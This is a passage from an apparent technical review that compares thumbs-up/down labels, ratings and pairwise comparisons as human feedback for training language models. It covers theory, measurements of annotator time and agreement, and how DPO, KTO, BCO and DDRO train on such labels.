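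The squashed end of the scale slows learning. There, an error of 0.01 in an average rating could mean mistaking a reward of 0 for one of 0.1. Ji and colleagues prove that the loss of a standard algorithm can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), even when every response gets an equal share of the ratings. Halving the loss then takes 16 times as many ratings. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

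Ratings can do even worse when the dataset covers the best responses well but some of the others hardly at all. A poor response with very few ratings may get a high average by luck, so the standard protection is to subtract a penalty from the averages of responses with few ratings. If rating noise has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, a penalty based only on the variance can be too small. For any large number of ratings, the paper constructs a problem on which the penalized method loses a fixed fraction of the reward range on average.

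These results favor comparisons, but they assume that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues recognize this and also analyze comparisons with the same distortion, so that the probability of a win depends on h(r) instead of r. Comparisons then lose their provable advantage. For one prompt and two responses, they prove that ratings need fewer than σ²/4 times as many labels as comparisons, where σ² is the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer labels whenever σ² is 4 or less, even when the noise has a standard deviation twice the width of the whole scale.

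That constant seems to favor ratings too much. If n ratings are split evenly between two responses and the noise is Gaussian, the estimated difference has a variance of 4σ²/n. The previous section gave 4/n for comparisons of evenly matched responses under the Bradley–Terry model. Ratings therefore require about σ² times as many labels as comparisons, and the two formats break even at σ = 1. The correction doesn't change the broader conclusion that, when both formats have the same bias, comparisons have no guaranteed advantage and the better format depends on the amount of noise.

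The model with equal bias also puts comparisons at a disadvantage. All distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards differ by at most 1, and the judge picks the better response at most 73% of the time. A judge comparing an excellent answer with a useless one would presumably pick the better one more often.

The theorems are about real-valued ratings, and thumbs labels violate their assumptions about noise. The idea of an increasing distortion still applies, because the chance of a thumbs up rises with a response's reward. High approval rates make each label less informative, as the previous section showed, but over a limited range of rewards they don't change the convergence rate from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/4). The failure caused by extreme ratings shouldn't occur either, since a thumbs label can only be up or down.

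### Training on differences between scores

A developer who already has a score for each response can train a reward model to predict either the scores themselves or the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues ask when predicting differences provably leads to better choices of responses. Their September 2026 paper keeps the human feedback fixed and varies only the loss, so it can't show which kind of feedback to collect from raters.

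The key assumption is that a score is the sum of a part that depends on the response and a shift that depends only on the prompt. For example, raters might score every answer to a medical question one point lower. The reward model can represent the response-dependent part but perhaps not the shift, so fitting the scores directly can distort what it learns about responses. Subtracting one score from another for the same prompt cancels the shift.

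When the model must choose from a finite list of reward functions, the guarantee for training on scores includes an error term that doesn't shrink with more data, even if the model's only error is in the prompt shift. The guarantee for training on differences has no such term. Comparing guarantees doesn't prove that one method is worse, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which training on scores keeps choosing a worse response, while training on differences finds the best one with probability approaching 1 as the number of prompts grows.

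For linear reward models, neither scoring nor comparing is always better. Suppose responses differ only in whether they have a certain feature, and 1% of them have it. Two random responses to the same prompt then differ only about 2% of the time, and in all other pairs the scores differ only by noise. Training on scores can still use every response, because it uses the level of each score. It is therefore more efficient here if the model can represent the scores correctly.

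A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt shows both effects. The responses fall into two groups. Which group is better depends on the prompt, and the data for each prompt come mostly from one group. The table shows how much more reward the model lost when trained on scores than on differences, so a positive number favors differences. The table gives the size of the prompt shift relative to the typical size of the part of the reward that depends on the response.

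| Share of responses from the rarer group | No prompt shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

In the top row, the data never contain both groups for the same prompt, so scores can show which group is better, because the favored group changes from prompt to prompt, but differences can't. With as few as 2% of responses from the rarer group, a moderate prompt shift makes differences the better choice.

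Lee and colleagues also tested the two methods on language model responses. They took 1,000 prompts, generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and scored them with three existing reward models. They then trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and used them to pick a response for each of the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, training on differences lost less reward than training on scores for all three reward models. With 512, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less.

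Human feedback rarely includes 64 labels per prompt. A chatbot user normally supplies one, so there is no difference between labels to train on. The scores also came from AI models, so the test doesn't measure the effect of noise in human feedback. A smaller experiment used scorers trained in the two ways to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition math problems. With linear scorers, training on pairs led to 16 solved problems, compared with 15 for the other method. With small neural networks, the totals were 13 and 10. These small differences are weak evidence because they come from single runs.

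Of the theorems here, this is the only one whose treatment of scores formally covers true binary labels. It requires only that scores stay within known limits and be right on average, so a thumbs up can count as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, with the approval rate as the reward. But the assumption about prompt shifts fits thumbs poorly. In the logistic model, raising the threshold by 1 lowers an approval rate of 95% to 87% and one of 50% to 27%. Stricter raters therefore don't subtract the same amount from every response's approval rate, so taking differences removes only part of the distortion.

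### When counting wins beats adding margins

Comparisons can also come with a margin, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that using the margin can make a ranking worse, even though it seems obvious that it should help. Their "binary" feedback is a win or a loss between two items, with the margin removed, so the result does not directly apply to thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback.

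A simple ranking method adds up the results of each item's comparisons. In the graded version, a win by three levels adds 3 and a loss by one level subtracts 1. In the win-or-lose version, every win adds 1 and every loss subtracts 1. Both versions eventually find the right order, but with enough comparisons, the win-or-lose version's error rate becomes negligible compared with the graded version's.

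This is because, in their model, the gap in quality between two items affects which one wins but not by how much. A narrow win is then as good evidence as a large one, and adding up margins only gives some comparisons more weight than others at random. In one of their examples, with four levels of margin, the formulas imply that the graded method needs about 22% more comparisons to match the win-or-lose method on two closely matched items. If larger margins are never more common than smaller ones, the graded method with four levels can need up to about 41% more comparisons.

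This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The wins and losses contain no more information than the margins they came from, but adding up margins is a poor way to use that information. A method designed for uninformative margin sizes would ignore the sizes and do as well as the win count.

Real margins probably carry information, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their "much better" choices more consistently than their "slightly better" ones. Under the model of Xu and colleagues, both kinds of choice should be about equally consistent for any pair.

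Their test on real data used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They took the difference between a user's ratings of two films as the margin, ranked the films using 70% of these margins, and predicted which film the remaining users preferred. Counting wins predicted better than adding margins. But no user compared two films directly, and the task was to predict the winner, which favors a method that counts winners. The test is good evidence that a few large margins can distort a simple sum. It doesn't show that asking people for a margin makes their feedback worse, because a better method could use the margin where it helps and ignore it elsewhere.

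## How quickly and consistently people give each kind of label

The break-even ratio depends on how often people err in each format, and which format is better value also depends on how long each judgement takes. Researchers have to measure error rates and times because theory doesn't predict them. Most of their experiments test pairwise comparisons against numeric scores or ratings, and only a few include yes-or-no judgements.

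### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to give either numeric scores or comparisons. Five tasks had right answers, such as the ages of people in photographs or the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, people gave opinions about advertising taglines and about image search results for "Internet".

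Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. For the two opinion tasks, "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with each other. The times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
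| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in every task, which is evidence against the premise that comparisons take more effort. Some of the differences in error rate correspond to very large differences in information. By the earlier formula, a judgement about city distances with a 17% error rate carries 0.34 bits, and one with a 46% error rate carries about 0.005.

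Comparisons may save less time per answer than they appear to in the table. If each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared items gave half as many answers as people who scored them. A single comparison would then have been much quicker than a single score only for spelling mistakes and city distances, and slower for taglines, circles and image relevance.

### Thumbs and long responses

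These results show that comparing can work better than scoring, but a thumbs label doesn't require a score. Estimating a person's age means choosing a number. Deciding whether the person is over 40 would probably take no longer than deciding which of two people is older, and it requires looking at only one face.

People can also take in most of these items at a glance, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several hundred words. In the spelling task, which involved the most reading, comparing took little more than a quarter of the time. But the people who compared were wrong 40% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. They may have been fast because they skimmed the paragraphs instead of counting the mistakes, and a developer wouldn't want them to save time that way.

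The tagline task is the closest of the seven to judging a chatbot's writing, and it had the smallest gap in error, at two percentage points.

As a rough estimate, a comparison takes between one and two times as long as a binary label once reading time is counted. If a judge needs P seconds to read the prompt, R seconds to read each response and D seconds to decide in either format, a binary label takes P + R + D seconds and a comparison takes P + 2R + D. The ratio is close to 1 for short answers to long prompts and close to 2 for long answers to short prompts.

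### Measured times

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a translation study, measured how much longer it takes to assess two texts than one. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations, nearly all of them produced by AI systems, and scored each translation from 0 to 100. A translation shown alone took 77.8 seconds on average. When two appeared together, each took 55.4 seconds, so a pair took about 111 seconds, or 1.4 times as long as a single translation. The ratio was 1.3 for news, 1.4 for social media posts and 1.7 for narrated videos.

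When texts are very short, reading a second one may add almost no time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a small experiment in which eight people rated captions from 1 to 5 and also chose the better of two captions for the same image. Rating took 10.2 seconds and choosing took 9.5, although half of the participants were slower at choosing. It also cites a study of art evaluation in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Picking a number evidently takes time, and a thumbs button would also save some of that time.

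Long answers are much slower to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a deliberately difficult question, a source document and two long answers from a language model. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, the average rose only to 455 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the small increase to the careful reading and reasoning that the choice already required. They did not time judgements of single answers. By the calculation above, judging one answer would take at least half as long as comparing two, because the annotator would still have to read the question and the document.

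Judges tend to take longer on difficult items as well as long ones. In translation data, *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) finds that evaluation time has a correlation of 0.33 with item difficulty and 0.24 with an estimate based on the length of the source text. Difficult prompts are therefore likely to take longer to label in both formats.

If the break-even ratio is at least 2, as it is in the basic Gaussian model for evenly matched responses, comparisons that take less than twice as long as binary labels give more accuracy per hour of paid work.

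Some researchers assume that comparisons are easier for people to give than both ratings and yes-or-no labels. In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) make this argument for a test of whether a classifier treats groups of people equally. Their test needs twice as many comparisons as single labels for the same statistical power, so it saves time only if a comparison takes less than half as long as a label. That is unlikely when the judge must read two items instead of one.

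### Agreement between judges

The most direct measurement of consistency in the two formats comes from *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), in which the same five annotators judged AI-generated videos one at a time, as pass or fail, and also in pairs. They agreed on 77% of the single verdicts and 55% of the comparisons.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer answers to choose from. The published statistics imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on the single verdicts and 30% on the comparisons. Chance agreement of 30% requires at least four possible answers, so the comparison task probably offered more than a choice between two videos. The single verdicts were still more consistent after correcting for chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the comparisons, on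 a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This result is only indirect evidence about thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback, because the annotators followed written criteria, such as whether bodies were deformed or objects moved in physically possible ways, while a thumbs up expresses general approval. Annotators can also agree without showing which video is better. If they all pass two good videos, they agree perfectly without ranking the videos, and they might then disagree about the comparison because the two are almost equally good.

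Lian and colleagues also cite about 89% agreement for VisionReward, which uses checklists of yes-or-no questions about images and videos. How much of that agreement could be chance depends on how often the answer is yes. If half the answers are yes, two people answering at random would agree 50% of the time, and the agreement corrected for chance is 0.78. If 90% are yes, they would agree 82% of the time, and the corrected figure is 0.39. Even 0.39 is well above the figure Lian and colleagues quote for VideoScore, which uses ratings with several levels and had a corrected agreement below 0.1 in one trial. Using only two levels may therefore remove much of the disagreement that makes ratings look worse than comparisons.

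Other experiments favor comparisons, though mostly by small margins. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators mark errors in single translations and choose the better of two. Agreement (alpha) on the direct choices was 0.24 for both Chinese-to-English and English-to-German, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for preferences derived from the error marks. The researchers had deliberately chosen translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement difficult in any format.

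In the image-caption experiment, people agreed on 85% of the preferences computed from ratings, 90% of direct choices between captions for the same image and 95% of choices between captions for different images. But each task had only ten questions, and the items differed between tasks. The 95% figure comes from pairs whose existing average ratings differed by 2.57 points on a five-point scale, which made many of the choices easy.

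A judge can be less consistent when scoring two texts together than when scoring one alone. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, when the same translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by an average of 9.7 points if translations appeared one at a time and 14.1 points if they appeared in pairs. Agreement between different translators improved slightly with pairs, as the average difference between their scores fell from 20.0 to 19.0 points.

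Clearer instructions can matter more than the format. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked experts whether each of two responses was correct and which was better. After pilot studies, they told the experts to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. These are different measures, so the matching final figures don't show that the formats are equally consistent. The experts also saw both responses when judging whether each was correct, unlike a chatbot user who sees only one.

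### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Even if judges agree within each format, the two formats might measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this by comparing ratings with pairwise choices for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated 1,000 single responses from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response in each pair was rated higher.

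The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In about 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the formats produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Much of this inconsistency could be ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, and found 62.7% agreement when they gave half credit if only one of the two labels was a tie. Under the same scoring rule, their results show 63.1% agreement between converted ratings and comparisons, so the ratings matched the comparisons about as well as another worker's comparison did. The format could still have an effect, because combining several workers' ratings should remove some of the noise. Ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI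 model, were also inconsistent for 58% of about 42,000 pairs, so differences between the two groups of people can't be the whole explanation.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that judges value different qualities in the two formats, especially when the responses are close. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately penalized the dense response. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people favor denser responses when rating them separately and care more about accuracy when comparing them. The evidence therefore suggests that judges' priorities change with the format, but it doesn't establish how.

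Thumbs labels would probably have produced even more ties. About 80% of the responses scored above 4. If those responses got a thumbs up and the rest got a thumbs down, and the two labels in a pair were statistically independent, they would match 68% of the time.

The format used for evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, another older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

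With only 553 test prompts, the difference between 4.3 and 5.0 could easily be due to chance. The advantage of training on comparisons disappeared under the other evaluation, but there is little evidence that it reversed. An experiment that evaluates both training methods only by comparison may therefore favor the comparison-trained model.

### Paid labels and volunteered clicks

The price of a paid label depends on the judge's wage and the work involved. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers marking errors in single AI outputs took 129 seconds and cost about 50 cents per output. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking the errors in one. A quick comparison can be cheaper than a detailed judgement of a single response, but this doesn't show that it is cheaper than a thumbs label.

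Wages can vary far more than the time each format takes. Bansal and colleagues paid crowdworkers $18 an hour, while Yasunaga and colleagues offered experts $250 an hour. The 419-second comparison described above would cost about $2.10 at the first wage and $29 at the second.

Users who volunteer a click have already read the answer for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't pay them for the click or for the reading time that makes annotation expensive. The developer still has to provide the button, store the clicks and filter out careless or malicious ones, and none of the studies discussed here measures those costs. Even if each label is nearly free, the developer can collect only as many as users choose to give.

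Thumbs feedback is cheap mainly because users volunteer it. A company that pays annotators to read and rate responses this way loses most of the saving. Users can also volunteer comparisons, as they do on Chatbot Arena, but the developer then has to generate a second answer, and users who wanted only one may not bother to read it.

### What a matched test would measure

The table describes each study that collected both single judgements and comparisons from people. None had the same judges give both binary labels and comparisons for the same AI responses at matched cost.

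| Study | Same judges in both formats | Yes-or-no verdicts | Same items in both formats | Time or cost by format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Time |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with both responses in view | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated cost |
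| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Yes | No | No | Time |

A matched test would use the same judges, prompts and responses for both formats. Each judge would see a given prompt in only one format, so that an earlier comparison couldn't influence a later thumbs label. Judges would spend the same amount of paid time on each format, including reading time, but the number of labels could differ.

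The test would measure the time per judgement, the approval rate, how often judges give the same verdict again after a few days, and how much approval rates differ between judges who see similar responses. These data would help separate judgement errors from differences in approval thresholds, the two sources of noise in the break-even formula. The test should include short and long responses, and both close and easy pairs, because the ratio probably changes with response length and with how close the pair is.

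The study would mainly measure how accurately each format recovers differences in quality for the same money. Because evaluation by comparison may favor comparison data, the reference for judging accuracy shouldn't come from either format alone. Researchers could use verified answers for factual questions and have a separate panel assess responses to other prompts in detail, using both formats. They could also include clicks from real users, counted at the developer's actual cost of collecting them, to show how much of the advantage of thumbs comes from the label itself and how much from not paying the judge.

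## How models are trained on unpaired binary labels

DPO, the standard direct method for learning from comparisons, can't train a policy on single responses labeled thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, as the two representative methods that can. Both start from the same formula as DPO and replace the missing second response with something else.

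### Why DPO needs both responses

The usual training objective favors responses with high reward and penalizes drift from the reference model. For any reward r, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that does best under this objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives y in answer to x. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

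r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

All logarithms in this section are natural. A developer can easily compute the first term by running the policy and the reference model on the response and comparing the two probabilities. The second term is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels.

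*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its training method on this cancellation. It keeps only the first term, the *implied reward*, with the policy in training in place of π*. If the preferred response has implied reward a and the rejected one has implied reward b, then

DPO loss = −log σ(a − b)

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises a to 2 and b to 1, the loss falls to 0.31. The change in probability that corresponds to an implied reward of 2 depends on β. With β = 0.1, each token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token answer has become about 10% more probable on average.

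Z(x) does not cancel between responses to different prompts, because its value depends on the prompt. A single thumbs-up response has no second response to subtract. A method for unpaired labels therefore needs a substitute for b, and KTO and BCO use different ones.

### KTO, step by step

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to text by replacing money with the implied reward. A response counts as a gain if that reward is above a reference point z.

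Ideally, z would be the average implied reward of the responses that the current policy would give to the prompt. Generating those responses during training is slow, so KTO estimates z from responses already in the batch. It matches each prompt with the response to a different prompt. If a batch contains the question about South Africa's president and a request for a sonnet, KTO computes how probable the sonnet is as an answer to the question and "Cyril Ramaphosa" as an answer to the request. It averages the implied rewards of these mismatched responses and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. Every example in the batch uses the same z.

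The mismatched responses show whether the policy has become more likely to produce certain text regardless of the prompt. If it has, z rises along with the implied reward of the good responses, so the loss falls little. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that using the matched responses would distort the average, because datasets often include them for being unusually good or bad, but they acknowledge that their own estimate is also biased.

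The loss depends on how far a response's implied reward is from z:

Loss for a good response = λ_D × (1 − σ(a − z))

Loss for a bad response = λ_U × (1 − σ(z − b))

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. Suppose z is 0.5 and a response has an implied reward of 2. If its label is a thumbs up, the loss is 1 − σ(1.5), or 0.18. If its label is a thumbs down, the loss is 0.82, and training will make the response less probable.

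In this formula, σ acts as the *value function*, which converts a gain or loss into the value a person would place on it. Tversky and Kahneman's function raises gains and losses to the power 0.88 and weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, numbers they estimated from people's choices about monetary gambles. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power with σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable, and they replaced the 2.25 with the two adjustable weights. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles. The formula's origin in prospect theory therefore isn't evidence that it describes users who click thumbs buttons.

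### One good example for every ten bad ones

The weights matter most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones. With equal weights, the bad responses could contribute ten times as much to the total loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of good responses) / (λ_U × number of bad responses) ≤ 1.5

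If a dataset has 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, and each bad response has a weight (λ_U) of 1, the weight of each good response (λ_D) should be between 10 and 15. A λ_D of 13.33, for example, gives the good responses a total weight of 13,330, against 10,000 for the bad ones. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports a test of this case that discarded 90% of the good responses in a dataset and set λ_D to 13.33. The trained model still did better than one trained with DPO.

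A popular chatbot would have the opposite imbalance. If users approve 95% of its responses, there are 19 good examples for each bad one. With λ_D = 1, the same rule puts λ_U between about 12.7 and 19.

The recommended range comes from trial and error, mostly on benchmarks that measure whether a model produces good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The weights change how much each label counts but add no information. With λ_D = 13.33, one accidental thumbs up has as much weight as about 13 thumbs down, so errors in the rarer label do more damage.

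### BCO and its link to DPO

BCO treats training as a classification problem. The classifier has to tell thumbs-up responses from thumbs-down ones, and its only evidence is the implied reward. Jung and colleagues use the standard loss for such a classifier, with a shift δ as the dividing line:

Loss for a good response = −log σ(a − δ)

Loss for a bad response = −log σ(δ − b)

Their central result is that this loss is always above the DPO loss for the same two responses. To see why, set δ to 0 and add the losses for one good and one bad response. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the sum is

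log((1 + e^(−a)) × (1 + e^b)) = log(1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b)

The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(b−a)). The classifier's loss adds e^(−a) and e^b inside the logarithm. Both terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is always larger. With a = 2 and b = 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the classifier's loss is 1.44.

Most of that gap comes from e^b, which is 2.72. The bad response has a positive implied reward, so a classifier with its dividing line at zero labels it good, even though the two responses are in the right order. Moving the line to δ is the same as subtracting δ from both rewards. This leaves a − b and the DPO loss unchanged, but the extra terms become e^(−(a−δ)) and e^(b−δ). Their product is the same for every δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is midway between a and b. In the example, the midpoint is 1.5, and moving the line there lowers the classifier's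 loss from 1.44 to 0.95.

With real thumbs labels, nobody knows the midpoint for each prompt, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average implied rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and updates it gradually during training. This works well only if most prompts have similar midpoints. If the overall midpoint were −1, the classifier's loss on the same two responses would be 2.18, higher than with no shift.

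The bound means that a policy with a low classifier loss must also have a low DPO loss on the same pairs. It doesn't show that the two losses lead to the same policy. It also doesn't show how many labels either method needs, so it doesn't determine the break-even ratio.

### How KTO and BCO differ in practice

The two methods also respond differently to examples that the current policy gets badly wrong. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the implied reward of a thumbs-up response, based on the gradients that Jung and colleagues derive, with all weights equal to 1.

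| Implied reward minus reference point | Push under KTO | Push under BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both methods barely update the policy on a good response once its reward is well above the reference point. When the reward is far below that point, BCO makes its largest updates, while KTO makes almost none. KTO's small updates protect it from some mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that they can also keep the policy from learning from difficult examples it needs.

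KTO and BCO also use different reference points. KTO's z can't be negative, and Jung and colleagues argue that this limits training. On responses typical of the reference model, the average implied reward starts at zero and must fall as the policy changes, because the policy moves probability from those responses to others. KTO raises good responses above z and lowers bad ones below it, which keeps the average close to z. Because z can't fall below zero, the policy stays too close to the reference model. BCO's shift can be negative, so it doesn't have this problem.

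The average implied reward can't be negative on responses that the policy itself generates, which is why Ethayarajh and colleagues set zero as the minimum. But they use mismatched responses from the dataset, so the average can be negative, and replacing it with zero can make a real difference.

### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

BCO's bound compares a good and a bad response to the same prompt. With unpaired data, it still holds on average if the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples have the same mix of prompts. The mixes would differ in the earlier example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly.

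Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 writing prompts and 1,000 coding prompts, and users approve 90% of the writing answers and 30% of the coding answers. A classifier that labelled every writing answer good and every coding answer bad would be right 80% of the time without assessing any of the answers.

A policy can't choose its prompts, but training can still lower the loss by making the labelled coding answers less probable as a group, since 700 of the 1,000 are bad. The 300 good ones may become less probable too, because they share many features with the bad ones, such as code blocks and technical vocabulary. The lost probability goes to unlabelled responses to coding prompts, which may be worse.

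In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each thumbs-down example by a *density ratio*, which is how common that kind of prompt is among thumbs-up examples divided by how common it is among thumbs-down examples. Writing prompts make up 75% of the thumbs-up examples here and 12.5% of the thumbs-down examples, so each thumbs-down example with a writing prompt gets a weight of 6.

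| Topic | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Weight per thumbs down | Total weight of thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Coding | 300 | 700 | 0.29 | 200 |

After weighting, the thumbs-up examples outweigh the thumbs-down ones by 3 to 2 on both topics. The topic no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use differences between answers.

Real prompts don't fall into two topics, so the weights have to be estimated with a model. Jung and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model, then train simple classifiers to predict the label from the prompt alone. The density ratio is the predicted probability of a thumbs up divided by that of a thumbs down, multiplied by the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up labels in the dataset. For writing prompts, this is 0.9/0.1 × 800/1,200, which gives the weight of 6.

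In one of their tests, the density-ratio weights and the reward shift helped more together than either did alone. But the loss in their 2025 revision has no density ratio, so results for "BCO" don't always include this correction. KTO's two weights can't replace it, because λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down examples, is the same for a poem as for a piece of code.

Reweighting makes the data less precise. The 100 thumbs-down labels on writing now carry three-quarters of the total thumbs-down weight, and by a standard formula for weighted samples, the 800 thumbs-down labels are about as informative as 175 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't correct for a topic that has no thumbs-down labels.

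The correction also works only for differences that show up in the prompt. If strict and lenient users ask the same questions, a classifier given only the prompt can't distinguish them, so the weights don't correct for their different approval thresholds.

### Estimating what approved responses look like

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, also estimate a density ratio, but between distributions of responses rather than prompts. They suppose that each prompt has one distribution of approved responses and another of rejected responses. Their method, DDRO, trains the policy to match the approved distribution without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or prospect theory.

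Suppose users approve half of the reference model's responses to a prompt. If the model gives a certain response 10% of the time and users approve it 80% of the time, that response makes up 10% × 0.8/0.5 = 16% of approved responses. DDRO therefore trains the new model to give that response 16% of the time. A model that met this target would resemble the reference model with a filter that removed every response a user would have rejected.

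KTO and BCO lower the probability of rejected responses. DDRO instead uses the policy and the reference model to calculate what the distribution of rejected responses must be, and trains the policy so that this distribution fits the thumbs-down examples. The ratio between the rejected and approved distributions then determines how far the method raises or lowers each response's probability.

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO approaches the approved distribution as labels accumulate, if the model is flexible enough to represent it. Their bound on the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels of the rarer kind. This is a stronger guarantee than KTO or BCO has, but it requires every prompt to have the same approval rate. The writing and coding example, with rates of 90% and 30%, violates that assumption. Higuchi and Suzuki found that training with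 the original loss was unstable, so their experiments used a modified loss that the theorem doesn't cover.

When users approve most responses, the target differs little from the model's current behavior. If they approve 95% of responses, the probability of even a response that everyone approves should rise only from 10% to 10.5%. This target accurately describes what people approve, but a developer who wants the best answer, not just an acceptable one, would need a method that changes the model more.

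### Splitting the DPO loss into single responses

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) starts from a weakness of DPO, which is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. Rewards of −9 and −10 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so both responses can become much less probable during training even as the loss falls. The policy may then start producing text unlike anything in the data.

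The DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs of responses to a prompt, is provably equivalent to a sum of two parts. The first part raises or lowers each response's probability according to a score, which is the response's average chance of beating another response minus one half. The second part uses no labels and keeps the policy close to the reference model. Ordinary DPO calculates this second part from only the two labelled responses, which fails to stop their probabilities from drifting up or down together.

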